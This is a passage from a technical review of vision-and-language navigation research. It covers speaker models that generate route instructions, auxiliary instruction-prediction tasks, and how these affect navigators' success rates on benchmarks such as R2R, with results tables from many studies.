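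These scores count only the chosen route, which averages 11.6 metres in the test buildings. But the speaker ranks candidates using what the agent would see along each one, and in an unfamiliar building the agent has to walk the routes to collect those views. The public leaderboard counts all movement, including walking out along each candidate and back. By that measure, the agent covered 1,257 metres per instruction, compared with 14.8 without ranking. Success rose from 35.1% to 53.5%, but SPL fell from 0.28 to 0.01, according to the leaderboard figures in Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019), *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*. The agent came within three metres of the destination at some point in 96% of cases, so its walks had covered most of the possible destinations. As Tan and colleagues point out, ranking is more practical for a robot that has already explored the building and stored what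 it saw.

### More buildings and a speaker that keeps learning

Augmentation requires no such extra work at test time, and most later work builds on it. Tan and colleagues call it back-translation, after the machine-translation practice of creating training pairs by translating target-language text back into the source language. People had described only about 7% of the possible routes in the training buildings, leaving the rest for a speaker to describe. Yet training on the speaker's descriptions of these routes raised their agent's success in unseen buildings only from 46.5% to 48.2%. They concluded that the agent needed more buildings, and that more routes through the same ones would not help much.

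Environmental dropout alters existing buildings as a substitute for new ones. A network represents each photograph as a long list of visual features. Ordinary dropout sets a random selection of these features to zero and makes a new selection for every view, so it can remove a chair from one view and leave it in the next. Environmental dropout removes the same features from every view in a building, roughly as if someone had taken out all the chairs. The speaker describes routes through the altered building, and the follower trains in it.

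The agent's success rate was 48.4% with ordinary dropout, hardly better than with no dropout, and 52.2% with environmental dropout. When the speaker and the follower had different features removed, success was only 49.0%, so the speaker's instructions seem to help more when they describe what the follower sees. In another test, the speaker described routes through the same buildings in which the researchers would evaluate the agent, and success reached 64.5%. That approach suits a household robot, which works in one home, but it no longer tests navigation in unfamiliar places.

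In both of these systems the speaker stops learning before the follower begins to use its text. Dou and Peng (2022), in *FOAM*, keep training it according to how useful its instructions turn out to be. The speaker first generates descriptions for some new routes, and the follower takes one training step on them. The follower then attempts a batch of human descriptions, and the speaker's parameters θ_S change by approximately

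Δθ_S = η (g_human · g_generated) ∇ log P_S(d | r)

Here η is the learning rate, and the two g's are the gradients of the follower's loss on the human and the generated descriptions. If the gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the speaker becomes more likely to produce such descriptions, whereas if they conflict, it becomes less likely to. A second loss trains the speaker to produce text from which the follower can reproduce the route.

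That second loss could in principle reward a private code, since it depends only on whether the follower can recover the route. The first ties the speaker to human language, because it favours text that prepares the follower for descriptions by people. Together they raised success in unseen validation buildings from 59.2% to 61.6%, and on the test set from 60.0% to 62.2%. Without the human-description signal the validation figure was 60.7%, and without the reconstruction loss it was 60.2%. These are differences of about a point between single training runs, so they are weak evidence about which loss matters more. On Room-across-Room (RxR), a benchmark with much longer descriptions, test success didn't change. Dou and Peng suspect that their speaker was too weak there to begin with.

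### Can people follow the instructions?

A speaker's instructions can help a navigating agent even when people struggle to follow them. In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) had 37 people follow instructions in nearly 12,000 attempts, navigating from a first-person view through the same panoramas the agents use. In unseen buildings, they reached the destination 36% of the time with instructions from Fried's speaker and 42% of the time with those from Tan's.

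For routes in the training buildings, the study also included new human instructions, deliberately damaged versions of them, and text from a simple template program:

| Source of the instruction | People who reached the destination |
|---|---|
| Human | 75.1% |
| Human, steps removed, repeated or reordered | 62.6% |
| Human, directions swapped | 58.9% |
| Human, objects and rooms swapped | 51.3% |
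| Tan's speaker | 47.7% |
| Template program | 43.6% |
| Fried's speaker | 42.3% |

The swapped objects and rooms imitate hallucination, in which a speaker mentions a landmark that is in a different place or doesn't exist. For example, an instruction might become "exit the bathroom" for someone standing in a bedroom. These swaps did more harm than the other kinds of corruption, but people still did better with the swapped instructions than with either speaker's output. The template program had an advantage over the speakers because it used the true labels of nearby objects, while the speakers had to recognise them in pictures.

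Zhao and colleagues found that BLEU and three other common measures of textual overlap poorly predicted whether people following the instructions would reach their destination. But SPICE, which compares the objects and relations mentioned in two texts, was useful for comparing whole systems.

Better handling of landmarks closed most of the gap between generated and human instructions. The system in *Less is More* (2021) first selects visual landmarks along the route, then writes the instruction around them. People following its instructions succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 75% for human instructions.

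General-purpose models don't always write good directions. *VTInstructor* (2026) gave instructions from several sources to the same fixed follower in simulated buildings. The follower succeeded 63.3% of the time with text from the specialised *VTInstructor* model and 61.6% with human text, but 48.6% with text from Qwen3.5-Plus and 21.7% with text from Claude Opus 4.6. The test only measured how well one follower could use the text, so the small lead over human text doesn't mean people would prefer the generated directions.

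### Why poor instructions still help

It is odd that text which misleads most people should improve a navigator. Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?*, looked into this by damaging the text on purpose. They took HAMT, a transformer-based navigator, and pretrained it on human data plus about a million speaker-generated instructions. They then fine-tuned it on intact human descriptions. Only the text in the first stage varied:

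| Text during pretraining | Success in unseen buildings |
|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 58.1% |
| All words shuffled | 55.9% |
| Instructions that belong to other routes | 51.8% |
| No pretraining | 45.8% |
| Empty text | 27.2% |

Shuffling the words of an instruction keeps its landmarks, and "couch go straight behind blue the" apparently works about as well for these agents as a grammatical instruction. The mismatched instructions are more revealing because their words have nothing to do with the route, yet pretraining on them still gave half of the 12-point benefit.

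Much of that benefit must come from the routes and the images. One pretraining task is to predict the next move, and a model trained with mismatched text still got it right 63% of the time, compared with 73% with the original text. A network can learn from images alone that routes tend to continue through doorways and along corridors. Pretraining with empty text gave worse results than no pretraining, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to damage to the part of the network that reads language. Real sentences seem to prevent this damage even when they describe the wrong route.

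This weakens the conclusions we can draw from augmentation. A follower that succeeds more often after training on a speaker's text may have become better at understanding descriptions or at guessing where routes go. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, and the second is close to the vision shortcut.

But the quality of the text still matters. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained one navigator on 14,000 human descriptions and another on 4.9 million generated ones from the ScaleVLN dataset, which covers 13 times as many buildings. The navigator trained on human descriptions had a slightly higher success rate (65.9% against 63.9%) and a clearly higher SPL (55.9% against 50.1%). Large amounts of synthetic data are useful as a first stage, but they didn't replace a small amount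 of good data.

### Letting the follower check the speaker

Wang and colleagues proposed a way to get both. Their flywheel is a loop with two models:

1. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on human R2R data, describes about three million unlabelled routes.
2. A navigator pretrains on these descriptions and then fine-tunes on the human ones.
3. The navigator tries to follow each generated description. If its path closely matches the original route, the description stays in the data.
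4. Descriptions that led the navigator along an exact match of the route become training data for a better speaker, which rewrites the ones that failed.

The check compares two paths, which is easier than comparing a paragraph with a series of pictures. Using it to select 400 of 783 generated descriptions raised the average SPICE score against human-written text from 23.7 to 25.4. Selecting with a standard image-text similarity model raised the score to 24.4, and asking a vision-language model to rate each image-text pair didn't raise it at all.

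Success in unseen validation buildings was 78.6% for the baseline and 82.4%, 83.6% and 84.4% after one, two and three rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first round, from the stronger speaker, before any filtering. The filtering and rewriting added another two points.

On the test set, the final navigator reached 85% success and 78% success weighted by path length (SPL). People score 86% and 76%, so they arrive about as often but by slightly longer paths. The test instructions were written by people, so the navigator's score is good evidence that the loop had not drifted toward instructions that only its own models understand. The check alone couldn't guarantee that, because it accepts any instruction this navigator can follow, including one that contains a mistake the speaker and navigator share.

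### Where these systems stand in 2026

Agents now perform close to human level on R2R, so much of the work has moved to R2R-CE, a version in continuous space where the agent moves forward or turns by small amounts and can bump into furniture. The flywheel's navigator, adapted to this setting, succeeded in 64% of test cases. Speaker-generated text is still a standard part of training. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) describes ScaleVLN as a foundational resource for training large navigation models.

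Newer methods change which routes the speaker describes. A navigator in training often strays from the demonstrated path, so the original instruction no longer matches its route. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write a new instruction for the detour, then trains the navigator to take that detour when given the new instruction.

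The speaker may hallucinate instructions for aimless paths, so each example is weighted by how well its text, especially the landmarks it mentions, matches the images. On R2R-CE, this weighting raised success from 57.2% to 62.6%, whereas giving every generated instruction full weight raised it only to 58.6%. On RxR, which has longer descriptions, the gain was about one point, perhaps because the speaker has more chances to make mistakes when describing a long walk in detail.

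In *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) use a single vision-language model to both describe routes and follow them, with no separate speaker. Their system, RSI-Nav, describes a batch of about 16,000 routes, tries to follow its own descriptions, and trains on those that lead it efficiently to the destination before starting the next batch. This raised success on R2R-CE from 52.9% to 68.6%, compared with 65.4% for the next-best system in their comparison. On the continuous version of RxR, success rose from 54.7% to 72.4%. A measure of how closely the agent's path matches the described one also rose, from 62.4 to 70.6, so the agent was not simply reaching the destination by other routes.

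Text scores again poorly predict how useful a speaker's labels are for training. RSI-Nav's descriptions score lower than the flywheel's on most measures of similarity to human descriptions, including SPICE (20.1 against 26.2). But when Li and colleagues had both speakers label the same routes and trained identical navigators on the results, the navigator trained on RSI-Nav's labels succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 36.8% for the one trained on the flywheel's.

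Because one network does both jobs, the loss for generating instructions now changes the weights that choose actions. Before self-training, the model reached 44.7% when it learned only to navigate, 47.0% when it also learned to describe routes from images, and 48.8% when the routes it described included actions as well as images. It learned from the same human and synthetic descriptions it already had, using them as outputs instead of inputs, so the gain didn't come from new routes or new text, although some of it may be due to the extra training. The model still generates the description in a separate pass, after processing a complete route, so nothing requires its internal state *while it is navigating* to reveal which instruction it is following.

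## Does a navigator follow better when its own route must explain the instruction?

A speaker that writes training text or ranks finished routes does not change the navigator's own objective. Since 2018, researchers have also built instruction prediction into the navigator itself. Some of these designs score the route the navigator takes, which in theory should be the better way to change its behaviour. In practice, they have often helped less than training the same network to describe routes demonstrated by others.

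### Rewarding routes that explain the instruction

Wang and colleagues introduced the matching critic in 2018, in a system called Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching (RCM). The critic, built much like Fried's speaker, takes the views and actions along the navigator's route and estimates how probable the original instruction is. The researchers train it on human descriptions of demonstrated routes, then freeze it.

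The navigator starts with imitation and moves on to reinforcement learning. It earns a reward for each step that brings it closer to the destination, and one more for stopping within three metres of it. The critic's score joins these rewards:

A_t = R_distance + δ · p(instruction | route)

Here δ is the critic's weight, and the researchers adjust p for the instruction's length. When A_t is high, training makes the navigator more likely to repeat the action it took at step t. The critic supplies only a number, so training can't use the critic's gradients to find small patterns that fool the critic.

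With both rewards, the navigator succeeded in 42.5% of cases in unseen buildings and 67.4% in the training buildings. Without the critic, it succeeded in 40.6% and 67.6%. The critic added about two percentage points in unseen buildings and nothing in the training buildings. Removing the distance reward as well lowered success in unseen buildings by another 2.9 points.

The benefit may not carry over to stronger navigators. When Zhu and colleagues added a similar reward to a stronger baseline, its success rate rose only from 46.4% to 46.7% in unseen buildings and fell from 58.6% to 55.7% in the training buildings.

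RCM's navigator cannot copy the instruction into the critic's input, which contains only views and moves. The reward could still favour routes that are easy to describe. If the instruction is "walk to the kitchen" and two corridors lead there, one empty and one with a piano, people who describe the second route will often mention the piano, so the critic will assign the bare instruction a lower probability on that route. The navigator would then get a higher reward for taking the empty corridor, although both routes obey the instruction. The distance reward limits this by favouring short routes. The critic did not lead to detours past extra landmarks either, since the average path in unseen buildings was 14.8 metres with it and 15.0 without.

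A more practical weakness is that the score covers the whole instruction, and a navigator can get most of it right and still end up in the wrong place. One instruction was to go down some stairs and on to a laundry room. The navigator stopped 5.5 metres away and scored 0.54, slightly more than the 0.53 for another route that ended exactly where it should.

Wang and colleagues also trained the navigator in new buildings with the critic as its only guide. The navigator received instructions but no demonstrations or destinations. It tried several routes for each instruction and learned to imitate the one the critic scored highest. Success rose from 42.5% to 61.3%, and the average path shrank to 9.1 metres. This effect is much larger than the reward had in ordinary training, but some of the gain may come from training the navigator in the same buildings where the researchers then tested it.

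### Retelling the route from memory

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues trained a navigator, AuxRN, to "retell" its route. A small language model takes the navigator's memory of what it has seen, one state per step, and predicts the words of the instruction. The gradient from this prediction flows back into the network that maintains the memory.

AuxRN has three other auxiliary tasks. It estimates how much of the route it has completed, predicts the angle of its next turn, and judges whether an instruction belongs to the current route or comes from another example. Zhu and colleagues tested each task separately, with these success rates in per cent:

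| Auxiliary task | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 46.4 |
| Retelling | 60.9 | 49.3 |
| Progress | 60.4 | 48.6 |
| Instruction matching | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Turning angle | 60.6 | 47.9 |
| All four | 62.9 | 50.6 |

In unseen buildings, retelling helped most, but estimating progress, which only requires predicting a single number, gave about three quarters of the same benefit. The difference between them is also small compared with the apparent noise. For retelling in the training buildings, the paper reports 60.9% in one comparison and 59.6% in another. It's hard to conclude that recovering the instruction matters much more than having some additional task.

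Adding all four tasks to speaker augmentation raised the success rate in unseen buildings from 50.3% to 54.8%.

AuxRN could copy the instruction to some extent. Its memory stores visual features, but the navigator uses the previous step's mixture of vision and language to decide which parts of the view to emphasise, so the instruction can leave traces in the memory. These traces carry much less information about the instruction than a state that holds the words themselves, and the retelling model predicted only 26% of words correctly in unseen buildings.

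The retelling model normally uses its own encoding of the words to decide which memories to consult. In one variant, it used the navigator's encoding instead. That encoding comes from a network that reads the sentence in both directions, so the features for each word can already contain information about that word and the ones after it. Word accuracy in unseen buildings rose to 38%, but navigation success fell from 49.3% to 48.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect overfitting to the retelling task, though the same result would occur if the features leaked the words the model had to predict.

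Zhu and colleagues also apply the retelling loss only while the navigator is being guided along demonstrated routes, never when it chooses its own. They switch the loss off during reinforcement learning because the navigator may stray far from the described route.

### Choosing the move that best explains the instruction

Kurita and Cho (2020), in *Generative Language-Grounded Policy in Vision-and-Language Navigation with Bayes' Rule*, make instruction prediction the way the navigator decides. Let X be the instruction, h everything the navigator has seen and done so far, and a one of the moves available now. Bayes' rule gives

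p(a | h, X) = p(X | a, h) p(a | h) / Σ_a′ p(X | a′, h) p(a′ | h)

Kurita and Cho assume that without an instruction every move is equally likely. The factor p(a | h) is then the same for all moves and cancels:

π(a | h, X) = p(X | a, h) / Σ_a′ p(X | a′, h)

A language model computes p(X | a, h) by predicting the instruction word by word and multiplying the words' probabilities. The navigator takes the move that makes the whole instruction most probable. In an invented example, it can go left, climb the stairs or stop, and the instruction's probabilities under these moves are 2 × 10⁻²⁰, 6 × 10⁻²⁰ and 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The policy then gives the stairs a probability of 6/(2 + 6 + 2), or 60%. The navigator makes this comparison before moving, whereas route ranking requires views from every complete candidate route.

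For a demonstrated move a*, training maximises

log p(X | a*, h) − log Σ_a′ p(X | a′, h)

With the first term alone, the model could learn to guess the instruction from the scene and ignore the move. The second term cancels the contribution of words that are equally probable after every move, much as a scene-only baseline does. Together, the two terms equal log π(a* | h, X), so this is ordinary behaviour cloning with an unusual way of computing the action probabilities.

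That computation makes it harder to ignore the instruction. If the words were equally probable after every move, the navigator would have to choose at random, whereas an ordinary policy that ignores the words can still prefer doorways and corridors. However, nothing in the loss prevents the language model from shifting probability, after an unlikely move such as turning back, towards sentences that nobody writes. Every normal instruction would then become less probable after that move, and the navigator would again have a preference based only on the scene.

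The navigator can't copy the instruction, because the language model predicts each word from the history, the candidate move and the preceding words. Many words are easy to predict from the preceding ones, but a word that is equally easy to predict under every move doesn't affect the decision.

Kurita and Cho compared this policy with an ordinary one, both with and without Fried's speaker-generated text. The figures are success rates in per cent:

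| Policy | Speaker text | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 51.9 | 38.0 |
| Bayes' rule | no | 48.1 | 43.4 |
| Ordinary | yes | 52.5 | 43.1 |
| Bayes' rule | yes | 56.3 | 47.6 |

In unseen buildings the Bayes-rule policy was better by 4 to 5 points. In the training buildings it was worse without the additional text and better with it. With the additional text, its paths in unseen buildings were longer (13.9 metres against 12.1), so success weighted by path length rose only from 39.2% to 40.5%. Averaging the log-scores of the two policies gave 43.7%, which suggests they make different mistakes.

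The same pattern appeared on Room-for-Room (R4R), a benchmark that joins pairs of R2R routes, so the described route is often not the shortest one. When both policies learned by plain imitation, the Bayes-rule policy succeeded less often in the training buildings (31.6% against 38.6%) but more often in unseen buildings (19.3% against 17.2%), where it also stayed closer to the described route.

An ordinary policy can memorise which way routes go in a familiar building, which doesn't help in a new one. Kurita and Cho explain their result by saying that their Bayes-rule policy is less prone to this overfitting. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule. The Bayes-rule policy uses the speaker's architecture and first learns to describe complete routes, while the ordinary policy uses the follower's architecture. Some of the advantage could come from that early training.

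**Which words matter.** The Bayes-rule policy also makes it possible to measure how much each word contributes to a decision. For a word w and each move a, Kurita and Cho calculate the share

q(a, w) = p(w | a, h, earlier words) / Σ_a′ p(w | a′, h, earlier words)

They then take the entropy of these shares, scaled to equal 1 when the word is equally probable under every move. The word's influence is one minus this entropy. With two possible moves, a word with a probability of 0.3 under both has no influence. If "kitchen" has a probability of 0.4 under one move and 0.1 under the other, its shares are 0.8 and 0.2, their entropy is 0.72, and its influence is 0.28.

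In one successful run through a familiar building, "right" and "walk out" had high influence as the navigator left a kitchen, "left" mattered at the next turn, and the words about the stopping point mattered at the end. In an unseen building, the navigator walked past its goal and then returned as "doorway" became influential again. These are only two examples, but the measure is more informative than a map of attention because it uses the same probabilities that determine the move. A high value shows that the word favours one move over another, but not that the preference is correct or that the navigator would go somewhere sensible if the word changed.

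### Training the speaker and the follower in a loop

RCM keeps its critic frozen. *Counterfactual Cycle-Consistent Learning for Instruction Following and Generation in Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) instead trains the speaker and the follower together through two loops. In the instruction loop, the follower turns an instruction into a route, and the speaker must recover the instruction from that route. In the route loop, the speaker describes a demonstrated route, and the follower must reproduce the route from the description.

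The loops train the follower in quite different ways. Let X and A be the real instruction and route, and X̂ and Â the generated ones. The follower's parameters move in these directions:

- Route loop: ∇ log P(A | X̂)
- Instruction loop: (log P(X | Â) − b) ∇ log P(Â | X)

The route loop is ordinary imitation with machine-written text. The instruction loop rewards the follower's own route, as the matching critic does, and b is a running average that reduces noise. Both loops run alongside ordinary training on human data.

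The method also alters buildings by blending in visual features from other buildings, while trying to preserve whatever the instruction depends on. The following table shows success in unseen buildings for each part:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Speaker and follower separately | 29.9% |
| Instruction loop only | 28.6% |
| Route loop only | 33.2% |
| Both loops | 35.1% |
| Both loops, with 17,000 undescribed routes | 37.7% |
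| Altered buildings, no loops | 41.7% |
| Everything | 43.5% |

Reconstructing the instruction from the follower's route made navigation slightly worse when this instruction loop was the only addition, but improved it by about two points when the route loop was also present. The altered buildings improved navigation far more than either loop.

The equations suggest one reason for the poor result. In the instruction loop, the speaker learns to produce the original instruction from whatever route the follower took, even a wrong one. The speaker sees only the environment and the route, so the follower can't pass it the instruction directly. But the speaker can adapt to the follower's mistakes, so the two could develop a private code in which wrong routes stand for instructions.

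The speaker's language shows no sign of drift. The instruction loop improved the speaker's scores against human descriptions, and in a study with 25 students, the best version of the full system received 68.6% of the votes against two older speakers. Training on human data probably helped keep the words tied to their meanings. The drop of 1.3 points could also be noise.

Compared with ordinary speaker augmentation, the complete method raised the success rate of Fried's navigator from 66.4% to 68.4% in seen buildings and from 36.1% to 43.5% in unseen ones. The altered buildings contribute much of this gain, so most of it should not be credited to the loops.

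### One network that follows and describes

*LANA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model to follow instructions and describe routes. One encoder processes routes and another processes language. Two decoders share these encoders, one to choose moves and one to write descriptions. The description loss sends gradients into both encoders, so it can change the features that the navigator uses, but it doesn't train the decoder that chooses moves.

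When LANA learns to describe a route, it receives the demonstrated route and the words of the instruction up to the current one. A mask hides the remaining words, so the model can't copy them. This training happens in a separate pass over the demonstrated route, so it doesn't teach the model whether its own moves match an instruction.

Joint training nevertheless helped in unseen buildings:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Success |
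|---|---|---|
| None | Following | 52.1% |
| None | Both tasks | 53.1% |
| Following | Following | 61.3% |
| Both tasks | Following | 65.7% |
| Both tasks | Both tasks | 67.9% |

The largest benefit came from describing routes during pretraining, on about 6.5 million mostly synthetic examples. Continuing to describe them during fine-tuning added 2.2 points on this validation set, but only about one point on the R2R test set and 0.2 on R4R. LANA's ablation doesn't include the training buildings, so it can't show whether the benefit is limited to new buildings.

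One likely reason this worked better than rewarding the navigator's own routes is that a description gives detailed feedback. Each word produces a gradient that trains the encoders to represent the relevant landmarks and turns, whereas the matching critic reduces the comparison between route and instruction to a single noisy reward for the whole route. If so, learning to describe routes helps the navigator perceive the right things, but it still has to learn to act on them through behaviour cloning.

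LANA can also describe the route it has just taken. In one run it entered a storeroom and reported that it had entered a bedroom. Wang and colleagues think it took the wrong turn because it mistook the storeroom for a bedroom. That's plausible, since the decoder that chooses actions and the one that writes descriptions rely on the same route encoder. But the description is written afterward, so the second decoder could name a bedroom for reasons that didn't affect the turn.

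### Navigators built on large models

Since 2025, several navigators have used one large vision-language model both to follow routes and to describe them, with the prompt determining the task. Joint training still seems to help. Li and colleagues report that learning to describe routes makes RSI-Nav better at navigating.

RSI-Nav uses all of its parameters for both tasks, with no separate decoders. When it navigates, it receives the instruction and eight past frames and predicts the next four actions. When it describes a route, it receives 32 frames and the full list of actions, but not the instruction. As in LANA, the model can't copy the instruction from its input, and the describing loss doesn't score the moves the model itself chooses.

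RSI-Nav's self-training favors routes that are easy to describe. The model trains only on descriptions it can follow, and it processes each route once, so routes that it describes badly or can't yet follow drop out. This makes the data cleaner but presumably also easier. For the routes that pass, the model learns from the original recorded path instead of its own attempt, so it doesn't learn to match descriptions to its own navigation errors.

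*Aux-Think* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an eight-billion-parameter navigator to reconstruct the instruction from the frames of a route and to write out its reasoning for each step. It adds the losses from these two tasks to the usual action loss. *MonoDream* (2025) includes a similar reconstruction task.

Aux-Think switches off both language tasks when the navigator is in use, because models that wrote out their reasoning before or after each action performed significantly worse than models that acted directly. The paper suggests that written reasoning goes wrong once a navigator strays from the ideal routes it learned from, and that even having to explain an action later can interfere with choosing it. This isn't direct evidence against instruction prediction, since the reasoning comments on each step rather than reconstructing the instruction. It does show that producing sensible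 language about a route and choosing the right moves can compete within one network.

How much of the network the two tasks share also seems to matter. *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction* (2025) trains an agent to describe its own actions, and reports that this helps navigation less if the two tasks share no decoder layers. Sharing every layer also has a drawback, because choosing an action and describing one must then use the same internal representation.

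Unlike some other recent systems, *StageVLN* (2026) does not train the navigator to predict language. It adds losses for scene structure, heading and progress along the route, and removes the extra prediction heads when the navigator acts. The heading and progress targets closely resemble AuxRN's angle and progress tasks, which had already provided a good part of the benefit of retelling without predicting any words.

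## What does a policy learn from predicting instructions or explanations it is never shown?

A navigation policy that receives an instruction as input can predict it partly by copying it. To prevent this, some researchers use text only as a training target, so the policy has to infer the words from what it observes. What it learns by doing so may also help it act. But this method can't train the policy to follow instructions, because it never receives any.

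### Predicting the steps of a plan

Hejna and colleagues distinguish goals, which describe the result ("put a watch on the table"), from instructions, which describe the steps ("pick up the watch", "go to the table"). Their policy receives the goal as text and predicts the instructions, which it never receives as input. Most work on robot arms uses the word "instruction" for what they call a goal.

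Their network has an encoder that turns observations into internal states z₁, …, z_t. An action head uses these states to choose the next action, and a language decoder uses them to predict the current instruction word by word. The loss for one demonstration is

L = −Σ_t log π(a_t | z₁, …, z_t) − λ Σ_i Σ_j log g(x_ij | x_i1, …, x_i,j−1, Z_i)

Here π is the action head, g is the decoder, x_ij is the j-th word of the i-th instruction, and Z_i is the set of internal states that the decoder may use for that instruction. The weight λ was 0.7 in one environment and 0.25 in the other. Both terms train the encoder, but the language term doesn't train the action head. The policy can run without the decoder.

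A mask restricts the decoder to Z_i, hiding everything that happens after an instruction is complete, so the encoder has to capture what the agent should be doing now. If the decoder could see the whole recording, it could infer the instruction "open the door" from the door having opened. Removing the mask lowered success from 70.3% to 50.1%, although the unmasked result varied a lot between runs.

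The larger experiment used BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms in which an agent moves objects and opens locked doors while seeing only part of its surroundings. A program that already solves these tasks supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers modified it to print its plan as instructions. On 500 new tasks from the hardest level, the agents had these success rates in per cent:

| Demonstrations | Actions only | With instruction prediction |
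|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 37.3 | 39.4 |
| 25,000 | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| 50,000 | 40.2 | 70.3 |
| 100,000 | 48.4 | 78.6 |
| 200,000 | 68.7 | 81.8 |

Instruction prediction helped most with a moderate amount of data. With too few demonstrations, the agent overfits even when it predicts instructions, and with enough, it can learn much of the same structure from actions alone. Adding instructions to half of the 25,000 demonstrations raised the success rate to 50.3%, while collecting another 25,000 demonstrations without instructions barely changed it.

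Instruction prediction raised success from 41.4% to 73.4% with 50,000 demonstrations even when the agent could see the whole grid, so the benefit doesn't come only from better memory of unseen rooms. The gain depends on how much planning the task requires. It was about two points on a BabyAI level where the agent only has to find an object.

The decoder's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the agent benefits, evidently because most of the words are easy to guess. The decoder predicted 88.4% of the words correctly with 12,500 demonstrations, when the agent hardly benefited, and 92.2% with 200,000.

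Results were weaker in the other environment, a crafting game with instructions written by people. The agent had to make items it had not seen anyone make. Instruction prediction raised success from 70.1% to 74.8% with 1,100 demonstrations and from 69.4% to 75.2% with 2,200, but made no difference with 3,300 or 5,000. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs. The choice of network mattered far more, since the game's original architecture, trained on the same demonstrations, never reached 10% success.

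### Predicting text the policy already has

A network with an extra prediction task might improve simply because it has more to learn. Hejna and colleagues tested several alternatives in BabyAI, each with 50,000 demonstrations:

| What the agent predicts besides its next action | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.2% |
| Its later actions | 37.0% |
| Which observations lie close together in time | 45.8% |
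| The goal text it already receives | 43.5% |
| The instructions it doesn't receive | 70.3% |

The most informative comparison here is between the last two rows. Both agents learn to produce text about the task, but the one that gains only about three points can copy its input without examining the room, while the other has to combine the goal with what it observes. Understanding the goal better can't explain the difference either, because encoding the goal with GPT-2, a pretrained language model, raised success only to 47.6%.

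Text that the policy doesn't receive can still be too easy to predict. ALFRED is a simulated household benchmark that normally gives agents both goals and instructions. Hejna and colleagues removed the instructions from the input and made them targets, and success hardly moved, from 28.3% to 28.5%. To find out why, they measured how accurately a model could predict the instructions with and without observations:

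| Environment | Goal only | Goal and observations |
|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| BabyAI | 86.4% | 92.4% |
| Crafting game | 53.8% | 65.1% |

In ALFRED, you can infer nearly all of the instructions from the goal. Someone who reads "put a watch on the table" can list the steps without seeing the room, so predicting them teaches the encoder little about the room. The same problem arises when a predictor can guess the instruction from the scene rather than the goal.

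The explanation seems right for ALFRED, but it doesn't predict the size of the benefit elsewhere. Observations improve prediction most in the crafting game, where the policy gained much less than in BabyAI. The test takes little compute and is still useful before training, since a gap close to zero suggests the policy will gain little.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) found a similar pattern without any text. Its agents had to keep track of a hidden state, such as a running count. Predicting the symbol for the current step did not help on two simple tasks. On a harder task, predicting an upcoming signal that revealed something about the hidden state raised the agents' reward in unfamiliar conditions from 0.61 to 0.80. When ordinary training already recovered the hidden state, even predicting that state directly hardly helped.

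### When the policy reads its own prediction

The crafting game comes from *Ask Your Humans* (Chen, Gupta and Marino, 2020), which connected language to action more directly. The researchers paid people to play 5,601 games in which the player had to make one of 14 items. Players typed an instruction for each step before carrying it out.

The resulting agent has a language generator that writes the next instruction, such as "go to key and press grab". The action network takes the generator's last hidden state as input, along with an encoding of the game. The agent therefore needs the generator to act, whereas the decoder in Hejna's design is a side branch that could be removed after training.

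The agent first learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each finished item. It succeeded in 69% of games on average on 35 items for which it had never received a demonstration or a reward. An agent trained the same way without language succeeded in 55%. Two other versions replaced the language generator with a network that either reconstructed the state of the game or predicted the next state. They did about as well on familiar items, but on new ones the first succeeded in only 30% of games and the second in 22%. Language probably helped because the steps for a new item, such as a cobblestone ingot, recombine steps from familiar ones.

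The researchers froze the language generator during reinforcement learning because they found that training it on the reward distorted its language. The language of the agents that translated through English drifted in much the same way when nothing kept it tied to its meaning.

The hidden state in this design could plausibly serve as a goal variable. The action network takes it as a direct input, and the agent kept the same instruction for 4.8 steps on average, roughly as a person would while carrying out one step of a plan. But the action network also takes the board and the item to be made as inputs, so it could choose good actions while relying little on the predicted instruction. A direct test would be to replace the state for "go to key" with the state for "go to tree" and see whether the agent heads for the tree.

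Mistakes in a policy's predictions can also harm its performance if it depends on them. Hejna and colleagues point out that writing "red door" instead of "blue door" could make an entire attempt fail. They built a transformer that wrote instructions for a second transformer to follow, and this system had a 36.8% success rate in BabyAI, about half that of their proposed method. This isn't a direct test of Chen, Gupta and Marino's design, because the first transformer passed on words instead of a hidden state.

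### Explanations that determine which rule an agent learns

Training data often fit more than one rule. In the experiment with the two bags, both the words and the camera angle predicted the correct movement. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) studies whether predicting text can determine which of several rules an agent learns.

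Their agents had to pick the odd one out of four objects. One object might be the only green one, while the shapes, textures and positions came in pairs. The agents trained with reinforcement learning and also learned to predict two kinds of text. When an agent stood next to an object, it had to predict a description of the object's properties. After it chose, it had to predict the reason the choice was right or wrong, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agents never received this text as input and didn't need it after training.

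Explanations made a large difference even when only one rule fitted the data. In a two-dimensional world, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents trained without them. In a three-dimensional world, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, where guessing gives 25%. In the two-dimensional world, the agents trained without explanations had mostly learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but had learned very little about shape or texture.

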